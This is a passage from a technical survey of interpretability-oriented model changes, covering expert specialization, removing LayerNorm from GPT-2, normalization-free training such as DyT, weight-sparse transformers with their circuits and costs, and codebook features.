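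Part of this advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues set up the test. They reported the best result from any expert in any layer, so a model with 64 experts per layer would have 64 chances where a dense model has one. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent to it. The original examples were half positive and half negative, but the filtered ones need not be. If an expert for French receives mostly French text and 90 percent of its examples are positive, a probe that always answers "French" has an F1 score of 0.95. On balanced examples, the same probe scores 0.67. More selective routers would make this imbalance worse, so the imbalance could also produce the trend they found.

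They also had a language model describe hundreds of whole experts. Most of the descriptions were of narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting formulas), and few were of broad subjects like biology. They chose examples by how much an expert changed the residual stream. This is a better measure than the router's weight, because an expert can be selected and still contribute almost nothing.

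Removing an expert is a more direct test. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) did this in image classifiers and measured which classes the model then got wrong. With 1,024 experts instead of 32, the damage from removing one was concentrated in fewer classes. This supports the idea that smaller experts are more specialized, though language has no equivalent of an image classifier's fixed list of classes.

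Mankash and colleagues' results show why specialized experts may still be hard to analyze. On an artificial task with 32 hidden causes, the choice of experts carried most of the information about which cause was present, both in their design and in an ordinary expert layer. But in the language model with ordinary experts, the output coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions (0.268 against 0.289). This doesn't contradict the result from Herbst and colleagues, who tested the neurons inside the experts. Those neurons may be specialized even though their outputs are mixed together.

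A single expert may also be the wrong unit of analysis. A layer with a hundred experts can't give each of many thousands of features its own expert, so most experts must handle several. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that a token's path through the experts of successive layers can have one meaning even when the experts along it have several.

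## Removing LayerNorm

LayerNorm keeps training stable, but a trained model may work nearly as well without it. If so, removing it would eliminate an obstacle to nearly every method of analysis. Several researchers have tried removing it from GPT-2, and others have trained models that use a substitute from the start.

### How LayerNorm ties components together

Suppose the residual stream has four numbers, and a token's score is the sum of the first and third numbers after LayerNorm (without $\gamma$ and $\beta$). Component A writes (2, −2, 0, 0) and component B writes (0, 0, 4, −4). Both have a mean of zero, so LayerNorm only divides their sum by its standard deviation $\sigma$.

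| Components present | Residual stream | $\sigma$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −2, 4, −4) | 3.162 | 1.897 |
| B only | (0, 0, 4, −4) | 2.828 | 1.414 |
| A only | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Removing either component, A or B, lowers the score by 0.483. If an analyst freezes $\sigma$ at 3.162, its value on the intact input, A contributes 2/3.162, or 0.632, and B contributes 1.265, so B looks twice as important as A. The frozen contributions add up to the score, unlike the exact effects.

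Freezing can also hide a component's effect entirely. If component C writes (0, 6, 0, −6), its frozen contribution is zero, because the score depends only on the first and third numbers. But C raises $\sigma$ to 5.831, which cuts the score from 1.897 to 1.029.

As described earlier, freezing $\sigma$ in GPT-2 Small gives an average error of 49 percent of the true effect. Researchers also freeze $\sigma$ inside the model to follow a path through several layers. They might miss a real computation by doing this, since LayerNorm can serve as the only nonlinearity in a toy network.

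### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

Freezing $\sigma$ at its recorded value doesn't change the model's output on that input. To remove LayerNorm, one has to use the same constant $\bar\sigma$ for every input:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had reason to think that replacing $\sigma$ with a constant might work, because $\sigma$ varies little between tokens, except at the first token of a text and the end-of-text token, where it is much larger. But making the change in every layer at once damaged GPT-2 Small so badly that further training couldn't repair it.

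Making the changes one at a time did work. Heimersheim fine-tuned the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, in steps of about 490,000 tokens. The best of five schedules went as follows:

1. Fine-tune the unmodified model for 200 steps.
2. Replace $\sigma$ in the LayerNorm before the first block's MLP, train for 20 steps, do the same in the second block, and so on.
3. Do the same for the LayerNorm before attention, but only where it feeds the queries and keys.
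4. Do the same where it feeds the values, with 30 steps between blocks.
5. Replace $\sigma$ in the final LayerNorm, before the unembedding.
6. Drop the separate, larger constants used until then for the first token and the end-of-text token.

The whole run took 1,200 steps, or roughly two hours on one GPU. What remains of each LayerNorm is a linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the next layer. If that layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of $\gamma$, and $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, then

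$$W\Big(\frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\Gamma Cx+\beta\Big)+b=W'x+b',\qquad W'=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma}W\Gamma C,\qquad b'=W\beta+b$$

The folded model has no normalization layers at all. (The extra LayerNorm in SoLU models is a separate problem.)

The order of removal matters mainly because training is sensitive to removing LayerNorm from the attention values. Heimersheim found training more stable when LayerNorm was removed from the queries and keys before the values. Baroni and colleagues also saw most of their exploding gradients while removing it from the values. In some runs they could remove all the MLP or query-key LayerNorms at once, but they always had to leave gaps between removals for the values.

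Each removal makes the loss jump, sometimes to about 20, but it usually comes back down within a few steps. If too many removals happen too quickly, the loss never fully recovers. One of Heimersheim's schedules removed LayerNorm from all the MLPs and attention layers at step 50, and the loss stayed above 3.1.

An early version of Baroni and colleagues' method worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models, so they made two changes. They measured the average $\sigma$ continually during fine-tuning and fixed each constant only at the moment of removal, because the average drifts as the model adapts. They also added a penalty to the loss,

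$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation at token $t$ just before the final LayerNorm and $\hat\sigma$ is its average over ordinary tokens. This pushes the model to give all tokens, including the first, vectors of similar size, so that a single constant suits them all.

With these changes, GPT-2 Small had no LayerNorms left by step 104, and training stopped at step 300. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters but needed only 2.7 times as many steps, which took 26 GPU-hours. The small increase in steps is encouraging for larger models, although GPT-2 Large and XL also needed a lot of expensive tuning.

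### What the removal costs

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves GPT-2's loss on that text whether or not it has LayerNorm. The fair comparison is therefore with a control that has had the same fine-tuning and kept its LayerNorm. Heimersheim tested the models on OpenWebText, on The Pile (a more varied collection of text) and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues:

| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText loss | Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
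|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Control, 1,000 steps | 2.989 | 2.880 | 29.82% |
| No LayerNorm, 1,000 steps | 3.014 | 2.926 | 29.54% |
| Control, 1,200 steps | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| No LayerNorm, 1,200 steps | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.025 to 0.034 nats on OpenWebText and by about 0.05 on The Pile. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like making the model a fifth smaller. Without the controls, removing LayerNorm would seem to improve the model on OpenWebText. The HellaSwag scores are not very informative, because guessing would already give 25 percent.

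Baroni and colleagues repeated the comparison for all four sizes of GPT-2. For their second test, they left out parts of The Pile that contain tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText: control | OpenWebText: no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Filtered Pile: control | Filtered Pile: no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
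| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, these gaps correspond to about 36, 16, 10 and 23 percent more compute on the refitted Chinchilla curve, from the smallest model to the largest. The figures show no clear trend with size, and each comes from a single model. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

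Much of the drop in performance on other text comes from the fine-tuning data. GPT-2 Large became 0.081 nats worse on the filtered Pile, and the control became 0.073 nats worse. Fine-tuning on more varied text might avoid most of this drop.

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused this. In each, an unusual combination, such as a line break followed by a tab, made the model extremely confident in wrong predictions, and the loss on some tokens was in the millions. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. A researcher can probably ignore three bad sequences, but they would be a serious fault in a product, and an average over familiar text would not have revealed it.

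*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with sparsemax attention and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. Removing all 25 LayerNorms raised the model's loss only from 3.197 to 3.206. But the removal took 5,000 extra training steps, and 3.197 is the loss before those steps. A control with the same extra training might have had a lower loss, so the true increase could be larger.

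### What became easier to analyze

Removing LayerNorm reduced the attribution error for GPT-2 Small's attention heads from 49 percent to zero. The error was 58 percent in the fine-tuned control. It falls to zero as a matter of algebra, because without LayerNorm a component's direct effect on the output scores no longer depends on the other components' outputs. The improvement still helps anyone who ranks heads by this effect.

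Baroni and colleagues expected a second gain, in attribution patching, and didn't find it. The intervention test described earlier, known as activation patching, takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once from the gradient:

$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupt}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupt}})$$

Removing LayerNorm did not make gradient-based estimates of how activations affect the output score more accurate on 480 prompts in which the model had to pick the right name to end a sentence. LayerNorm had seemed a likely source of error because it cancels any change in the length of the residual vector, so the gradient in that direction is zero even when a large change would matter. The error must come mostly from other nonlinear parts, such as softmax and the MLPs.

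Removing LayerNorm made attention patterns only slightly easier to read. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention on the first token fell only from 55 to 45 percent, so attention sinks don't depend mainly on the vector's large length.

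Baroni and colleagues didn't measure whether removing LayerNorm makes circuits smaller, and Somani's experiments suggest that removing it isn't enough to do so. Somani looked for circuits that make the right choice on every prompt in a fixed set, so that a solver, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, could check them. For choosing the right closing bracket, the only circuit that passed kept all 144 attention heads. A circuit for closing quotation marks needed just three connections, but only after Somani had replaced attention heads with short programs that a person can check by hand.

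Removing normalization did make the proofs themselves easier. Without it, a token's score is a linear function of the final residual vector $r$, so one can calculate exactly how much disturbance the answer can withstand. If the right token leads by $m$ and the two tokens' output weights are $u$ and $v$, no change of less than

$$\frac{m}{\sum_i|u_i-v_i|}$$

in each coordinate of $r$ can reverse their order. For example, if the lead is 2 and the weights differ by 1, −1, 0.5 and 0, the limit is 2/2.5, or 0.8.

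Somani designed BandNorm, a substitute for LayerNorm, to suit solvers. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the number of logical statements per connection was about 113,000 with BandNorm and 66,000 with normalization removed. BandNorm also did worst in training, with losses of 3.32 and 3.33 at GPT-2 scale, so removing normalization after training was better on both measures.

### The final LayerNorm has a separate job

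All of the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues attribute part of the overconfidence to confidence neurons, which work like component C in the example above. These neurons hardly affect which token scores highest, but they lengthen the residual vector, and the final LayerNorm then shrinks all the scores together. The three most important ones in GPT-2 Medium remain after LayerNorm is removed, but replacing their activity with its average no longer changes the loss.

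Baroni and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proposes another cause. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the correct one's score is higher by 2, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.127. Doubling the length of the final residual vector doubles the lead to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018, though the model has learned nothing new. The final LayerNorm prevents this by undoing any change in length. Without it, training keeps pushing the scores up whenever the correct token is ahead.

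Their remedy is a penalty that keeps the final vector's length near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' penalty instead uses the current average as its target, which can grow.

Kanavalau and colleagues also found a simpler way to remove the layers. They mix each normalization layer with a linear one,

$$g\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma$$

and lower $g$ gradually from 1 to 0 in all layers at once. Here $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of $x$, $c$ is a constant chosen to make the two parts agree as closely as possible at the start, and $\tilde\gamma$ is learned. (For GPT-2, they used a version that also subtracts the mean.) Abrupt removal everywhere had ruined the model, but gradual removal everywhere didn't.

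On OpenWebText, their fully LayerNorm-free models did better than Baroni and colleagues' for GPT-2 Small and Large and worse for Medium and XL. On the unfiltered Pile, their XL model had a loss of 2.65, compared with 130 for Baroni and colleagues' XL model, so removing LayerNorm doesn't always cause such failures.

They recommend keeping the final LayerNorm because it makes training more stable. Removing the others makes the connections between layers easier to follow, but the error in attributing output scores to components comes entirely from the final LayerNorm, so someone who mainly wants exact attribution has to remove that one too.

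### Does the edited model explain the original?

Heimersheim meant the edited model to replace GPT-2 Small as a test subject, and for that purpose it needn't match the original. Heimersheim also argued that because GPT-2 adapts so easily, freezing $\sigma$ probably doesn't obscure important behaviour in ordinary models. This doesn't follow, because a model that can learn to do without LayerNorm may still use it beforehand. For example, someone who studied only the edited GPT-2 Medium would conclude that the confidence neurons do nothing, but disabling them in the original raises the loss.

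The other doubt is whether the method works on larger models, since even GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has only 1.5 billion parameters. The first version of Baroni and colleagues' paper concluded that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. By the time they presented the work at ICLR 2026, they had changed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and claimed only that these particular models can perform comparably without it. Their slides list as open questions whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL and what causes the overconfidence and the instability.

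### Training without normalization

Researchers would not need to remove LayerNorm after training if they could train without it. For a long time, they managed this only in very small language models. Kanavalau and colleagues' gate is a partial solution, because the model starts training with normalization and finishes without it. They tested the gate by training models of 1 to 30 million parameters on children's stories, with six random seeds per size. Removing every normalization layer raised the loss by 1.8 percent in the smallest model and 0.8 percent in the largest. The smaller gap at 30 million parameters is encouraging, but all the models had only eight layers.

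Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, went much further in scale by replacing each normalization layer with a different nonlinear function. They plotted the inputs and outputs of LayerNorm in trained image and speech models. For any one token, the points lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all of its coordinates by the same number. But tokens with larger values have flatter lines, so together the points form an S-shaped curve much like the function tanh, which rises steadily from −1 to 1. Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh or DyT, applies such a curve to each coordinate separately:

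$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single learned number for each layer. Small inputs pass through almost in proportion, and extreme ones flatten out.

They trained LLaMA models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens each:

| LLaMA model | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT | Average score on 15 tasks (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.513 |
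| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.529 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.536 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.549 |

These are by far the largest models in any of these experiments, and the task scores are the same to three decimals. The losses could still differ by almost 0.01 before rounding, and when losses are this low, even a small gap takes a lot of compute to close. The 70-billion-parameter model was also trained on only about three tokens per parameter. Language models needed more care than image models, and Zhu and colleagues had to add a learned scaling factor after the embedding and adjust the starting value of $\alpha$.

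Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that DyT lowered the loss of a model with 64 million parameters by 27 percent when the training text had only 1 million tokens, because it kept the model from memorizing them. With 118 million tokens, DyT raised the loss by 19 percent in the same model and by 28 percent in one with 3.78 billion parameters.

These results may be compatible with Zhu and colleagues'. Verma's main runs lasted 5,000 steps, or about 160 million tokens counting repeats, less than a thousandth of what the LLaMA models were trained on. DyT may mostly slow early learning. When Verma doubled the training time for models with a modified form of attention, the gap between those with and without DyT fell from 0.89 to 0.46 nats. Raising $\alpha$ also reduced the penalty, so some of it may come from poor settings.

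DyT can also make training fail. Two of Verma's six runs with a small Llama-style model stayed near their starting loss. When Verma replaced SwiGLU with a gate that uses GELU, all three runs succeeded. SwiGLU's multiplication may push values into the flat ends of the tanh curve, where the model can hardly learn. Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models trained without such failures, so careful settings can probably prevent them. Still, anyone replacing both normalization and the activation function should test the changes together.

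Later work has looked for better curves than DyT's. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces Derf, which uses another S-shaped curve, the error function, in the form $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$, where $s$ is a learned shift. Derf outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT in image, speech and DNA models. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm under a simplifying assumption and proposes a related function that treats extreme values more like normalization does.

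### Is a tanh layer easier to analyze?

DyT helps with some calculations because each output coordinate depends on only one input coordinate. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, therefore uses DyT in place of LayerNorm to compute the Jacobian of an MLP block efficiently. The Jacobian is the table of how strongly each output responds to each input.

DyT doesn't solve the attribution problem, though. If two components each write 1 to the same coordinate and $\alpha$ is 1, the output is $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96. Either component alone would give 0.76, so the second adds only 0.20. Components in a real transformer write to most coordinates, so they would interfere with each other almost everywhere. An analyst also can't fold DyT into the next layer's weights.

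DyT may even be harder to freeze than LayerNorm. An analyst can make LayerNorm linear on a given token by fixing one number, $\sigma$. DyT has a different slope for each coordinate, so a model as wide as GPT-2 Small would require 768 fixed numbers per token in each layer.

DyT also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, as an activation function does in the MLP. This could help an analyst if features line up with single coordinates. A fairly simple test would be to train two small models that differ only in normalization and compare how well people can describe their residual coordinates across the full range of activations.

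For now, the main argument for DyT is efficiency. Zhu and colleagues' preliminary measurements suggest that it speeds up training and text generation, but linear replacements can save time too. Kanavalau and colleagues made a 30-million-parameter model generate text 15 to 18 percent faster by folding away all but its final normalization layer.

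## Forcing most weights or activations to zero

Removing LayerNorm does little harm to a model, but it leaves the dense weights and polysemantic neurons in place. Researchers have tried to remove these obstacles with more drastic changes. Weight sparsity forces nearly all of a model's weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Activation sparsity lets only a few neurons or features be active on each token. Both have let researchers explain simple behaviours unusually clearly, but they can make a model many times more expensive to train.

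### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained weight-sparse models on Python code. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. Update all the weights with AdamW as usual.
3. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

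Suppose a matrix may keep only two of its four weights, which are currently (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). An update, exaggerated here for illustration, changes them to (0.8, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1). The two largest are now 0.8 and 0.4, so the others are set to zero and the matrix becomes (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0). The third connection has replaced the second. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

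Gao and colleagues started with a dense model and steadily reduced the number of weights allowed to be nonzero over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set all but the largest quarter of activations to zero in most places in the model, which helped up to a point. A dense table of common token pairs contributed directly to the output scores, so the sparse weights didn't have to store those pairs.

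A neuron with so few connections can't spread one concept over many residual channels (the individual coordinates of the residual stream). According to Leo Gao's post *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, the main advantage is being certain that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, a variable is either a set or a string, and the model must continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

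To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node $i$ a switch with a learned number $\tau_i$. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation $x_i$ stays at its average over the training text. They then adjusted the switches to

$$\text{minimize}\quad L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of nodes switched on})$$

A switch is either on or off, so it has no useful gradient, and the researchers used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, at which the model assigns the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

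The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier comes from comparing circuits with equal task loss in a sparse and a dense model that had the same pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit from the otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model needed the circuit's nodes.

The dense model may have been at a disadvantage because the pruning treats single residual channels as nodes, and dense training does little to align features with those channels. Using neurons as nodes is less of a problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a feature basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

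### How a sparse model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. It starts with two neurons in the first MLP layer:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | positive | positive |
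| Opening single quote | positive | negative |

In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The last token always has the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive value makes a double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely.

The circuit remembers which quotation mark opened the string and reproduces it, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes as exactly the algorithm a person would expect. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without choosing a task first.

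They also checked what the nodes do on ordinary training text. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But they picked this example for its clarity, and other nodes had less consistent meanings.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It finds the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second attention head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer by using an attention sink as a threshold. The head attends to the sink unless the average is high enough to outweigh it.

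Two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10, so this method should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model fails on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Similarly capable dense models also failed on the long lists.

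Predicting new mistakes is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. But the bracket circuit is much less tidy than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

### Sparser models and larger models

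Making the weights sparser without changing the model's total size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss, because the connections could go in more places and each neuron needed fewer of them.

The second result does not avoid the tradeoff on current hardware, which also spends time on the zeros. A model with 10 million nonzero weights out of a billion does about ten times as many operations as one with 10 million out of 100 million, unless its programs can skip the zeros.

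Gao and colleagues also couldn't keep circuits easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 Small has. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this limit as a challenge. Training on more text may make the problem worse, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, and companies train their models on far more text than these researchers used.

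### Why sparse weights are so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. Much of the extra compute is needed because GPUs are built for dense matrices.

A GPU does most of its arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. This is efficient because the GPU can load neighbouring numbers together and reuse them. As with sparse attention, the GPU can skip only blocks that are entirely zero. Even if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights, so the GPU can't skip it.

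A program can skip the zeros by using the GPU's general-purpose cores instead of its Tensor Cores. On NVIDIA's H100, however, the general-purpose cores do about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Skipping zeros should therefore save time only if fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the researchers found skipping them worthwhile below 1 percent. Tensor Cores can also skip zeros if every group of four weights has two, but this at most doubles their speed.

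Training is even harder to speed up. Any zero weight might become nonzero at the next step, so the program has to compute gradients for every weight. AdamW also stores two running averages for each weight, and training worked less well when the researchers discarded most of these. The gradual change from dense to sparse further limits the speedup, since there are fewer zeros to skip in the first half of training.

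New chips wouldn't fully solve the problem. A chip for scattered weights would have to send each one separately to the right place, and the wiring would take up room that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

Gao and colleagues see several ways to make this training more efficient. Many neurons die during training, and better ways of reviving them would leave fewer parameters unused. The training program could also use an approximate method to choose which weights to keep, or choose them less often. Sparse weights could also be combined with a mixture of experts, so that the model uses only some of its weights on each token. But Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever train the most capable models this way. They aim for a fully explained model of moderate size, perhaps as capable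 as GPT-3.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit can perform a task even if the intact model doesn't use that circuit. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can create behaviour the model didn't have, because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training.

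In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, so it must mostly have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences.

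Normalization makes this kind of cheating easier. Switching off most nodes shortens the final residual vector, and the last normalization layer scales it back up. A few nodes that normally contribute very little can then determine the answer. When Drori froze the normalization at its original values, the circuits became much larger but didn't consistently generalize better, so normalization can't be the only problem.

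These results don't fully apply to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the inactive nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Using averages may be more faithful, but it required about 100 nodes even for the "he" and "she" task. The hand-checked circuits also have stronger evidence behind them, especially the bracket circuit, which predicted mistakes in the unpruned model.

Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. The 16-fold difference still needs to be measured again with a stricter method. A commenter on the post suggests switching off sets of nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or to disrupt it, since a real circuit should keep working whichever of those nodes are missing.

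### Explaining single weights

One can avoid pruning by examining when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then tried to describe those places by writing up to 100 short programs, such as one that checks whether the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one is a word.

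To test a program, they restored the weight only at the positions where the program predicted it mattered, and then only at the other positions. If restoring it at the predicted positions undoes 90 percent of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight, and restoring it elsewhere undoes 15 percent, the score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, or 0.85. A weight passes if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all positions.

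| Model | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Python may be easier to describe.

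A shorter ICML 2026 version of this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the higher figures. By the stricter test, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description, even in the best model. Describing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases. The experiment is good evidence that sparse weights are easier to explain than dense ones, but it is far from explaining a whole model.

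### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model together with bridges that translate between its activations and those of a dense model before each attention and MLP layer.

Each bridge has an encoder, which turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder for the opposite direction. Besides predicting text, training pursues these goals:

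- The bridges should translate activations accurately both ways.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represented the type of quotation mark. They computed how the channel's value would change if a string had opened with a single quote instead of a double quote, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel for lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" had a weaker effect.

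Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these results are preliminary. They chose the channels by hand, and changing a model's output by intervening along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. The two models also make errors on largely the same tokens, but so do dense models trained with different random seeds, which may work quite differently inside.

Bridges still require compute to train the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest training it only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception. This would need less compute, but researchers couldn't use the sparse model to explain the rest of the dense model's behaviour.

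### Making a finished model's weights sparse

It may be cheaper to make a finished model sparse, as Draye and colleagues did with attention. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated each dense weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB,\qquad hW\approx\sum_i (h\cdot A_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $A_{:,i}$ is the $i$-th column of $A$, and $B_{i,:}$ is the $i$-th row of $B$. Each term reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and an analyst can switch it off separately.

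Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered this to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion, over 100 times as many.

That comparison excludes GPT-2's original training, which is reasonable only if the goal is to analyze an existing model. The converted model is also much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models, with about a third as many nonzero weights as the original had weights, rather than about a thousandth.

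Its circuits were about as small as those of the model trained from scratch on two of four tasks. On the other two, switching off the scratch-trained model's circuits did almost no harm, so they probably weren't the right circuits. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. This test doesn't show that one could convert the whole model, because the errors from many replacements added up in GPT-2.

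### Codebooks

Activation sparsity limits how many features a model can use at once. An early example is *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), which gives a layer a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. The layer finds the $k$ codes closest in direction to its activation vector and passes on their sum. Each code is either on or off, so weak activations cannot carry hidden information the way they may in SoLU models.

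The first test used an artificial task with 100 hidden states and a transformer with only 128 neurons in each MLP layer. Some codes matched a single state, and others matched a state together with the digit that followed. The codes identified states with an average precision of 97 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best neurons. Replacing the active codes with another state's codes made the model predict what would follow that state. But the version analyzed, with one code active at a time, made a valid move only 64 percent of the time, while the model without codebooks did so 97 percent of the time.

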